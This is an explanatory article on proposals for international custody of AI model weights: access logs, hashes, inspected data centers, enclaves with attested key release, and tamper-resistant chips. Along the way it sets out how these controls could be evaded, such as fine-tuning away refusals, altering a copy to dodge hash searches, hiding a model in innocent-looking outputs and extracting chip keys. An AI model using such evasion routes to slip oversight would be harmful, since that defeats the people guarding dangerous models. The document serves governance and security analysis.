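# International custody of AI model weights in monitored enclaves with logged access

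## Model weights, custody and the log

International custody of model weights is an arms-control idea for artificial intelligence in which states would keep the weights of their most capable AI models in known places, with agreed rules on who may load, copy, alter or run them. An international inspectorate would check a log of each such event. No regime of this kind exists, and most proposals supply only part of one: a treaty text, a design for a secure chip, or a security standard written for companies rather than states.

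### Weights as files

A large AI model of the kind behind chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest models have a trillion or more. During training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Running inputs through the trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

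Model weights are a file, so anyone who can read them can copy them, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. At one or two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot detect a theft by looking for a shortfall, as they can with plutonium if they have the right instruments.

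Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model and usually takes far less computation than the original training. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen customers' requests and cut off customers it distrusts. It can't do this to someone who has the weights, and that person can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to work on superintelligence, writes in the *Summary* of its research on verification that no defense to date can stop a determined attacker with the weights from bypassing the developer's rules for the model's behavior.

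### Fine-tuning under a computation threshold

Regulators and treaty drafters often decide which models deserve attention by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but learns only afterwards what the model can do. This is a large part of the argument for thresholds in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which also lists the uncertain gains from training after the main run as a weakness of such thresholds.

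The size of that weakness is easy to work out. Text reaches a model in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly another four, for a total of about six. In a European Commission example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is also about six per parameter per token.

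Now take a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token (many large models use only a part of themselves at a time). Call it M. Its holder wants to fine-tune it on a billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books:

6 × (5 × 10^10 active parameters) × (10^9 tokens) = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

In the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote at MIRI, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, about thirty times more, and the same figure stands in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. Their definition of a training run does include fine-tuning. The run is simply too small, and M's holder could use 33 billion tokens before reaching the line. On sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, the largest cluster that the draft permits outside monitored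 facilities, the billion-token run would take a little over five hours at the chips' rated speed. (The sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so a trillion one-byte weights only just fit. In practice the holder would need more chips, or would leave the weights alone and train a small add-on to them.)

European law has a similar gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative minimum for such a model, so modifying even the smallest one would have to take more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times the computation used in the run on M.

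The compute thresholds exist to control the making of new and more capable models, and a threshold low enough to cover M's fine-tuning would also cover a great deal of harmless work. But they do little to help a government that worries about what others might do with one particular model. That government needs a rule that applies to the weights themselves, wherever they go and however little computation anyone uses on them.

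### The life of one model

Suppose State A has trained a model, M, at Site 1, and M is a covered model, meaning that an agreement's rules apply to it. The log below is an illustration with invented dates, names and hashes. It combines parts of several proposals, and no government has agreed to any of it.

| Event | Sample entry | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 3 March, 09:00. State A declares model M, version 1: 10^12 weights, trained at Site 1. | State A's government | All parties to the agreement |
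| Hash | 3 March, 14:20. M version 1, all files: 7c1e…a9. | Site 1's operator, with an inspector present | Inspectorate and State A |
| Storage | 3 March, 16:05. Vault 2 at Site 1 holds two encrypted copies of 7c1e…a9. | Site 1's operator; the inspector countersigns | Inspectorate and State A |
| Request to load | 11 March, 08:30. Two custodians ask to load 7c1e…a9 on 128 chips for job 417. Approval at 10:10. | The custodians, then the approving body | Inspectorate and State A |
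| Fine-tuning run | 11 March, 10:15 to 11:34. Job 417: input 7c1e…a9, data 52f0…3b, 10^9 tokens, 3 × 10^20 FLOP. | The cluster's software, with a digital signature | Inspectorate reads the entry; the data stays at Site 1 |
| New version | 11 March, 11:40. Job 417 output: M version 2, hash e04d…17, parent 7c1e…a9. | The cluster's software | Inspectorate and State A |
| Copy to a second site | 14 March, 07:00. Drive 88 leaves Site 1 with e04d…17, encrypted. Arrival at Site 2 at 15:45; hash matches. | The operators of both sites | Inspectorate and State A |
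| Deployment | 20 March, 00:00. Site 2 runs e04d…17 on 512 chips with filter F3 on. | The cluster's software at Site 2 | Inspectorate reads the entry; prompts and outputs stay with State A |
| Deletion | 2 September, 10:00. Site 1 wipes both copies of 7c1e…a9 and destroys their key. | Site 1's operator, with an inspector as witness | Inspectorate; all parties see the change of status |

The last column reflects a design choice to tell the inspectorate times, places, quantities and hashes but leave the content with State A. Other designs disclose more. For runs above their threshold, Scher and colleagues would have states show inspectors all the training code and data, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what.

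Everything after the first row of the log depends on the declaration, which inspectors can hardly check from the log itself. They can only compare it with other evidence, such as what the state's chips could have trained. But they can insist that the declaration be complete. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that a model repository can contain configuration files, custom code, evaluation material and deployment instructions besides the weights. Some models run only with the custom code. Without the files needed to run them, declared weights would be of little use for any later test.

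The hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives an entirely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. The inspectorate can therefore keep M's hash without having the model itself. Software companies already do something similar. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signed list contains the hash of every file in a model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Its purpose is to let users check that a download is genuine, and an inspector could use it in the same way on the contents of Vault 2. The inspector would recompute the hash of each stored copy, compare it with the entry of 3 March and count the copies.

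A hash identifies a specific file, though, so it can't show an inspector that two different files contain versions of the same model. Engineers routinely round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. If they do this to M, the rounded version behaves almost identically but has an unrelated hash. Sharif, in an internet draft that no standards body has adopted, proposes that developers sign the full-precision and rounded weights separately. That works for developers who want to keep an honest record, but anyone who wants to hide a copy from a search by hash can do so by altering one digit in it.

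The request to load the weights is the first step that involves people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to protect models against the most capable intelligence services. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies and government specialists. The draft requires two authorized people to approve operations on weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted tier. Both would work for the company. An international version would add an outsider, and *model locking* is one way to do this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips encrypt the weights during training, and nobody can deploy or transfer the model until a third party approves. Researchers can still train and evaluate the model without that approval, so the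 sample log goes further by requiring approval for each fine-tuning job. The inspector's work here is mostly clerical, checking that each load has an approval and a stated purpose and that the job that follows fits the purpose.

In the 79 minutes given in the fine-tuning entry, 128 H100s at their rated speed can perform about 6 × 10^20 operations, and the entry accounts for half of them. The gap may be innocent, since chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data, but the missing half would also be enough to fine-tune M on a second, undeclared billion tokens. Chips also often repeat operations to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 FLOP may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25 (Scher and Thiergart 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). An inspector therefore cannot tell from the entry alone whether undeclared training took place. *Domestic frontier AI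 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an international AI agency modeled on the nuclear one, with on-site inspections that tally with the usage reports data centers send in. For this entry, inspectors would go to the hall and confirm that it contains 128 chips and not 256.

Custody can cover version 2, which the computation threshold could not, because its log entry names a parent. Version 2 can therefore inherit M's status as a declared model, however small the run that produced it. Scher and Thiergart describe signed audit trails that could show whether one model is a derivative of another with only a few changes, and they estimate that these would take one to three years to develop. The trail depends on an accurate record of what comes out of the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes in an aside that software at the boundary cannot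 just assume that a training job's outputs are the trained weights, because an operator could encode the real model in output that looks harmless.

The sample log's move to Site 2 follows Thiergart and colleagues, who want any transfer between sites above a set bandwidth to be made on encrypted physical media. This is slow, but it gives the inspector a numbered object with a departure time and an arrival time. However, drive 88 still contains version 2 after Site 2 has read it, and the log has no entry for wiping the drive. An inspector who keeps a running inventory would notice that version 2 now exists in three places and ask to see the drive.

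He compares the hashes again at deployment to check that the model at Site 2 is the one that passed whatever tests the agreement requires. Developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before they release it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that protected hardware could hash the weights and code at each stage and sign the result, a form of attestation. Filter F3 stands for the agreed oversight, here a program that screens inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. The entry records that somebody switched the filter on, but doesn't prove that it runs on every request.

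Deletion is the weakest of the nine entries because the inspector can watch the operator wipe two copies and destroy a key, but cannot confirm that no third copy exists. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* warns that even organizations that don't cheat may find it hard to withdraw a model once they have cached it, built it into other systems or fine-tuned it into derivatives. For example, the operator deletes version 1 of M in September, but version 2, which contains nearly everything that version 1 did, is still running at Site 2.

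### Custody at rest and custody in use

Between 3 and 11 March, M was stored encrypted in a vault. This is custody at rest, the easier half of custody. Nobody needs to read the weights, so the operator can store the file and the key separately, and an inspector can confirm this with a seal, a count and a hash. A regime meant only to lock away a retired model would need little more.

Once the custodians load a model, they have to protect its weights in use. Training, fine-tuning and inference all need direct access to the weights, and the chips process them unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory. They also confine the machines that handle weights to an isolated part of the network, where only tested and signed code may run and a physical limit caps how much data can leave. The limit works because the weights are much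 larger than the text a model produces. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take about eleven and a half days to leak, while ordinary text would pass easily.

A useful model spends most of its life in this second condition. Version 2 went into service nine days after the fine-tuning run and was still running six months later. The SL5 draft is meant to protect a company's models from foreign intelligence services and disloyal employees, with the company as the defender. An inspectorate, however, has to allow for the possibility that the host state itself wants the extra copy, in which case the people who sign the code and maintain the limit on the link would be under suspicion.

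Scher and Thiergart reduce the problem of checking how a model is used to two conditions. The verifier must know of every running copy, and the agreed oversight must apply to each one. The sample log is relevant to both, since its entries for loading, copying and deployment make up a list of running copies, and the deployment entry names the filter. But the log helps with the second condition only if the first is met. If State A has a copy of M at a Site 3 that does not appear in the log, even perfect oversight at Site 2 cannot establish how State A uses M.

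They think that a state could meet the first condition by keeping weights in the data center where it trained them, or in a few others, under security strong enough to withstand insiders working for the state itself. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years. They are more doubtful about the second condition, because an inspector has to confirm that the filters are really running, and the hardware belongs to the party being inspected. They suspect that existing chips are not secure enough for that.

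Proposals for custody and the objections to them differ on four questions. Can anyone trust the hardware that guards the weights and signs the log entries when the inspected state physically controls it? Can an inspectorate rule out copies that never entered the log? Can a log prove that a state followed the rules without revealing what it used the model for? Would defense ministries accept such terms for models they have come to rely on?

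## The case for a few inspected data centers

Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's AI chips could withstand a state that has them in its own building and can take them apart. An inspectorate could wait for better chips, or it could put its own people and cameras around the chips, as arms inspectors have done with missiles and reactors for decades. The main argument for people and cameras is that they could be in place sooner. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away, whereas inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such chips and still expected them to take two to five years.

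Inspectors with access to a data center can do much of what missing technology would otherwise have to do. If they don't trust a chip's signed report of the code it is running, they can read the code, and if they don't trust its reported location, they can go and look at the chip. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to admit foreign officials to buildings they would rather keep closed.

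### Keeping the weights where they were trained

Scher and Thiergart's most important proposal for custody is to confine a model's weights to the data center where they were trained, or to that one and a few others. If this works, an inspector who knows which data centers hold the weights knows every place the model can run. Users can be anywhere, since they send text in and get text back, as cloud customers already do. Scher and Thiergart list earlier work on the idea, including a 2024 RAND report on securing weights and a then-unpublished study by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford.

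They rate the proposal as having medium feasibility in one to five years, meaning that it requires some new technology, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. All their ratings assume that governments around the world want the result about as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating is therefore a rough estimate of the engineering difficulty, assuming that political support already exists.

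The rating also depends on security holding against the host country's own insiders. Since the guards, the network engineers and the people who hold the keys might all be acting on the host's orders, Scher and Thiergart conclude that other countries would have to help run the security and probably monitor it continuously. They describe the proposal as otherwise straightforward, but meeting this condition is most of the difficulty. They expect to face states willing to spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. They also write, citing the RAND report, that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, which is hard to reconcile with the lower end of their own range.

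They still prefer confinement because they think the other ways of knowing where a model runs are worse. One alternative is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, and then track those chips. This fails if the host extracts the secret key from a single chip, and they doubt that current chips could prevent that.

A more speculative idea is to split the model. A monitored data center would compute one small but necessary part, perhaps a single layer, while the rest ran on unmonitored chips. The inspectorate would have far less hardware to monitor, and even a secret data center could not run the model alone. But the host might work out what the missing layer does or train a substitute for it. The monitored center would also see only the numbers passing between layers, not readable text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators could send the text as well, and that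 the center could run a small sample of requests through the whole model to check that the two match. Even then, the center would need the same protection against the host's insiders as a building that held all the weights.

The last alternative is to put nearly every AI chip in the world under controls that stop it from running unapproved models. They estimate this would take two to six years, and think it is probably hopeless for any model that runs on consumer hardware.

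Confinement depends less on special chips than these schemes do, and it builds on security work that AI companies already want to do to protect their weights from theft. Scher and Thiergart also argue that inspectors have a fair chance of noticing a large training run because it needs so much hardware, but that running a finished model needs much less. Strong security around the weights may therefore be the only way to monitor inference, and it has to be in place before the weights get out.

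That argument is persuasive for a model nobody has trained yet, but weaker for one that a company has already installed in dozens of data centers, because the company would have to pull the copies back and then convince an inspector that it had found them all.

### What inspectors and cameras can check

Suppose State A agrees to the arrangement for Site 1, where it trained M. Inspectors would start by counting the chips and checking their identifiers against the declaration. They could then compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. Five thousand H100s need about 6 megawatts, so a reading well above that would suggest that State A had left some chips out of the declaration. The comparison gets harder if the building contains both old and new chips, or other computers alongside the AI chips.

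Data centers already have security cameras, but the inspectors would probably install their own, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters one. Goods would enter and leave through gates that both sides watch, as the US and the Soviet Union did at some missile plants under their arms treaties. Scher and Thiergart rate this monitoring as highly feasible in under two years, and suggest the parties might also jointly monitor the network traffic in and out, which is more directly relevant to weights. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips too. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a slow link to everything else that could carry the text of users' requests but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would use the cameras to check that nobody had changed the cabling.

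The inspectorate has to rely on people to learn what happened before the cameras went up. A technician may know that somebody copied M to a drive the week before the first visit, which no instrument installed afterwards can show. Scher and Thiergart propose interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and whistleblower programs that offer asylum. They rate both as highly feasible within a year. Neither needs new technology, and both can reveal violations that nobody thought to monitor for.

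Inspectors who read code learn secrets, so Scher and Thiergart also describe a way for them to read less of it. State A would let inspectors examine the code of a permitted job once, while instruments recorded the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards, the instruments would check that the chips kept to the recorded pattern, and inspectors would return to the code only when the pattern changed or State A introduced a new kind of job. Scher and Thiergart think this could work in under two years, though they are unsure how much the patterns vary. A model answering questions about sports would probably produce much the same pattern as the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. This helps the host keep its secrets, but it also means that inspectors can't learn from the pattern what the model is for.

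Most of these tools were designed to keep track of chips. A rack of chips is heavy, and a camera can record someone wheeling it out, whereas M fits on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it may be easy to verify that a building's security would stop the theft of chips, but harder to verify the much higher level of security that weights need. They rate watching the gates "high", and they rate keeping the weights inside "medium" with a range of up to five years.

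### Separate sites for AI

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centers apart from sensitive military installations and other computing, which they think is highly feasible within one to two years. If Site 1 stood on an air base, every visit would risk showing foreign inspectors military activity unrelated to AI, and State A would have good reason to refuse. Other computers in the building would make the electricity readings harder to interpret, and cutting the power in an emergency would also cut off service to everyone who relied on them.

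START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, set a precedent by barring the parties from basing intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, partly to make monitoring easier. Following the advice adds little to the cost of buildings that don't exist yet, and is worthwhile even if there is never a treaty. But it separates only the buildings, so if State A's armed forces use M over a network, their requests still pass through Site 1, wherever it is.

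### A draft treaty built around chips

The most detailed version of the inspected-building approach is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would limit training to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections.

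| Training run | Rule | Time needed on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval on site, monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

Someone with sixteen H100s could reach the reporting line in a week but would need years to reach the general ban. Scher and colleagues had these times in mind when they set the limit outside monitored facilities at sixteen H100s. The times assume that the chips work in a low-precision format at half their rated speed.

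Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states would have to move every larger cluster into a declared facility. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely if necessary. Each state would give the technical body a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until the body certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues also consider moving the clusters in stages, starting with data centers of more than 100,000 chips, but they worry that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

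The training rules depend on on-site inspection. Before a run between the two main thresholds, inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and at the end, and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

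A host could use the draft's log of who looked at the training data to trace a leaked trade secret or patient record. That log protects the host from the inspectors, while the custody log for M is meant to protect everyone else from the host.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but puts an international agency in charge of approving training runs. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead unless the agency has asked for more time. The agency keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the November draft passes that information to the US and Chinese governments. Two rivals who distrust international bodies might well prefer to send their own inspectors, but each would then learn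 more about the other's projects and hold a veto over some of them. A host mainly concerned with secrecy would do better with the agency.

Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as evidence that states will accept intrusive inspections. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The scale is plausible for AI too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, most of which probably had no AI chips. But Scher and colleagues caution that precedent shows only that an arrangement is feasible, not that it will work.

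### What the draft does with weights

The draft requires nearly everything for chips that the sample log records for M: a declaration, an inventory, notice of transfers and a witnessed destruction. Under its articles on training and chips, a state would not have to register a finished model's hash, count the copies of its weights or report that one had moved. MIRI's summary of the remaining articles mentions no such duty either. The closest provision is Article VII, under which the technical body coordinates security standards at monitored facilities, and those standards could include protection for weights.

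The draft would still produce some custody as a by-product, because large models need many chips to run. M barely fits on sixteen H100s, so anyone serving it to more than a few users would have to use a declared facility, where inspectors would be watching. The effect weakens as models get smaller. Scher and colleagues place gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion weights, above the 10^24 line, but at one byte per weight it fits on two H100s, which anyone could keep in an office without telling the technical body. Storing a copy of any model requires no chips.

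The inspectorate might become a custodian, since it can ask for the final trained model. Nobody has written the annex that would set out how it receives and keeps that copy.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using those. They think an agreement could prevent large modifications, so theirs sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. An owner of sixteen chips would pass that limit after 73 days, which would breach the agreement, but no inspector would be present. Smaller modifications, like the fine-tuning of M on a billion tokens, would be legal and nobody would have to report them.

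This would be a serious gap in a custody regime, but it is a reasonable choice in a treaty against superintelligence, because training a published model to help with cyberattacks may do a lot of harm without bringing superintelligence any closer. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop AI development before anyone had trained a model capable of catastrophe. They say one reason not to wait is that, once such a model existed, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means. A government that thinks some existing weights are too dangerous to circulate would therefore need a stricter agreement than this one, and the confinement proposal would be a natural part of it.

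The first five articles contain no rule on military use and no exemption for armed forces. Read literally, they would apply to a defense ministry's cluster of twenty chips as they would to a company's. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, but it does not mention defense. In MIRI's summary of all fifteen articles, military force is a last resort against those trying to build superintelligence. The summary does suggest that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, but that promise would come long before the treaty and would not be one of its articles. Scher and colleagues note that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the dangers they pose. That would bring back the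 problem that Scher and Thiergart wanted to avoid by building them elsewhere.

### What inspection would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing some useful AI, losing the American lead, burdening industry and financial markets, risking leaks of sensitive information and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse. The first three drawbacks come mainly from halting AI development. A regime that guarded weights while training continued would avoid much of them, but the risks of leaks and abuse would remain.

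Inspectors might be able to see health records, bank data, trade secrets and classified material. Supervision, logging and the ban on removing storage devices would help to protect this data. But inspectors can remember what they see, and a good training method is much easier to remember than a trillion weights. The draft limits this danger, probably by accident, because runs above the reporting line may use only techniques on the approved list, which leaves few new methods to steal. A custody regime that let research go on would have no such list, so its inspectors would be exposed to a rival's newest ideas. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with access to code might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, until what they had learned was out of date. They think that could take from a few months to a couple of years if progress were fast.

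Authoritarian misuse is the harder problem to contain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to concentrate AI infrastructure in a few places, monitor training runs and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also propose safeguards, including multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

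Their reply is convincing only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others will see a definite increase in state power weighed against a speculative danger. Custody of weights alone would be less intrusive, since inspectors can monitor a vault without keeping files on thousands of scientists. But each government would still have the most capable models in a few buildings and a treaty obligation to control who uses them. Inspectors would check that the weights stayed there, but unless the agreement also covered use, they would have no authority over how the government used them at home.

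There is also a risk that a state with working chips might break out of the agreement quickly, and adding inspectors would not remove it. Scher and colleagues admit this risk and accept it in order to keep today's AI in use. They see an advantage in having a few known sites, which other states could disable more easily. Under a confinement regime the weights would be at those sites too. If State A expelled the inspectors from Site 1, it would still have the building, the chips and M, and nothing inside the building would stop the chips from running. The other parties would know at once and could impose sanctions. Article XII of the draft, as MIRI summarizes it, permits targeted cyber or military action, but only against attempts to develop superintelligence, and a state that went on running M might not be attempting that.

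## The case for hardware that enforces and records custody

Better hardware could make State A's chips depend on the inspectors' consent, so that M would stop running at Site 1 if State A expelled the inspectors. A chip could keep M's weights unreadable from outside the chip, load them only for approved jobs, sign a record of every job, and stop working when its authorization expires.

The best argument for such hardware is that it could check compliance without revealing secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that states would ideally have a trusted third party inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied, but that the major powers would find it extremely hard to agree on one. They propose using a device instead. Foreign inspectors who read a state's training code learn its methods, while a processor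 could check the same code against a rule and send out only "yes" or "no".

Hardware would also work when no inspector is present, and could prevent some violations that a camera would only record. Scher and Thiergart add that if the controls on chips were strong enough, inspectors might not need to know where the chips were. A government that would never admit foreign officials to a military data center might accept chips there that enforce agreed rules, if it trusted that the chips would not be used to spy on it.

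### How an enclave receives the weights

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's operator. For AI models, it usually combines a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete software computer whose memory the server's processor encrypts, with a GPU running in a similar protected mode. Chips process weights unencrypted, so an enclave has to decrypt them, but it can limit where the unencrypted weights exist.

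NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a company can run its model on somebody else's servers. For version 2 of M at Site 2, the steps would be:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software that will run them, and writes a policy listing the hardware and software that may have the key.
2. The operator of Site 2 starts this software on its servers. As it loads, the machine hashes each part, from the startup code to the program that answers requests. These hashes are the measurement.
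3. A verifier outside the enclave sends a random number that it will use only once.
4. The processor and the GPU produce signed evidence of what they are, which security features are on, and what the measurement is. The evidence includes the random number. This is the attestation.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, an unfamiliar measurement or a disabled security feature.
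6. If everything matches, a key broker sends the decryption key through a secure channel into the enclave.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The operator supplies the servers, power and network but never holds the key that decrypts the weights. That key is commonly 32 bytes long, so control over a terabyte of weights depends on who can release those 32 bytes.

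In a custody regime, the inspectorate could hold the key, or several governments could hold it together. *C8s* (2026), a security design for clusters of servers, lets the owner of a secret keep it in a service the owner runs. The cluster checks the attestation and forwards each request to the owner, who can refuse it. An inspectorate that ran such a service abroad would learn of every attempt to load M at Site 2 and could block it without sending anyone there.

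Enclaves also suit custody because an inspectorate can tolerate outages better than a company can. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the operator can still cut the power or block the network, which is a serious weakness for a business that needs its model to be available. It would not trouble an inspectorate, since a server without power cannot run M.

However, the strict check makes software updates harder. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to a driver or to the program that answers requests changes the measurement, and somebody has to approve the new measurement before the keys are released again. State A would need the inspectorate's approval for every security patch. If approvals were slow, State A would have to choose between running M on outdated software and not running it.

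The same machinery can write the log. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server program with public source code that loads secret weights inside an enclave, hashes them, and puts the hash into the signed evidence. An inspector who has read the program can trust the reported hash without seeing the weights. In M's log, this would support the deployment entry for Site 2 better than the operator's word.

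### Weight Custody Manifests

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released an open format for this kind of lock, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Each manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the measurements and hardware evidence a machine must present to get the key. The model's builder and the custodian who releases the key both sign it. Under a treaty, State A could sign as the builder and the inspectorate as the custodian.

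The exchange follows the steps above, with a precaution against relayed evidence. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The broker then encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. A machine that passed off the enclave's evidence as its own would receive a key it could not decrypt.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, shows how changing one measurement stops a broker from releasing a model's key. A short program writes a manifest, signs it with both keys and registers it with the broker. It then requests the model's key twice, answering a fresh challenge each time. The first request reports the approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The second reports a different measurement, representing a modified server program, and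 the broker refuses because that measurement is not on the list.

Suppose an engineer at Site 2 edits M's server program to switch off filter F3. The edit changes the program's hash, so the new measurement is not on the list, and M stays locked the next time somebody tries to load it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the program would have the same effect, because the broker can detect that the software has changed but not whether the change matters.

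The demonstration used made-up evidence and a placeholder key, with no weights and no enclave. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that all 91 tests in the public test suite likewise check the logic under artificial conditions and skip the GPU's cryptography. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The specification is still a developer preview.

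Siddique also points out that an approved measurement does not make software safe. An approved program that has a function for exporting weights will pass the check every time and can still export them. Inspectors would therefore have to read the program before approving it. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine enclave from an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key. Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on such chips are well documented.

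The manifest's renewal requirement may be its most useful feature for a treaty. An enclave must renew its authorization at set intervals, or the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key. If the interval were one day and State A expelled the inspectors, the inspectorate could refuse the next renewal, and the enclave would stop serving M within a day. This depends on the software wiping the key from memory, which Siddique says the example code cannot establish.

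### Locking the weights during training

Siddique told Help Net Security that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". But State A both built M and hosts it. Its engineers had readable weights at Site 1 before anyone encrypted them, and later encryption does not affect copies already made. The manifest would be suitable if State A lent M to State B and wanted to stop State B from copying it. For a state's own models, the chips would have to encrypt the weights as they came out of training.

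Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that could do this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt and sign whatever left. M's weights would leave Site 1's chips encrypted, and only approved devices could decrypt them.

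If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a wipe of the secret keys, including the one that signs the device's statements. The enclosure could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of their study, Petrie and colleagues note that different parties might need to design and make the processor and the enclosure. Two rivals could each make one, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other's work. They also want the whole design to be open source and the supply chain to be monitored closely enough to satisfy every party. Scher and Thiergart worry that one side might still add a hidden way to extract the keys.

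The guarantee processor would follow rules that its controller, either the chip's owner or a group of states, could change. One rule could cover fine-tuning. A limit on computation would be nearly useless for this, because job 417 took only about 2 × 10^18 operations on each of its 128 chips, or about 40 minutes of work.

Banning training altogether is also difficult. Fine-tuning relies on backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, which is mathematically very similar to operations a chip needs for other work. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of blocking backpropagation as low, estimate that it would take two to fifteen years of work, and say it may be impossible. They are more hopeful about a list of permitted jobs, which they think would take two to five years. An authority would approve specific code for running a specific model on a specific kind of server,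 and the chips would run nothing else.

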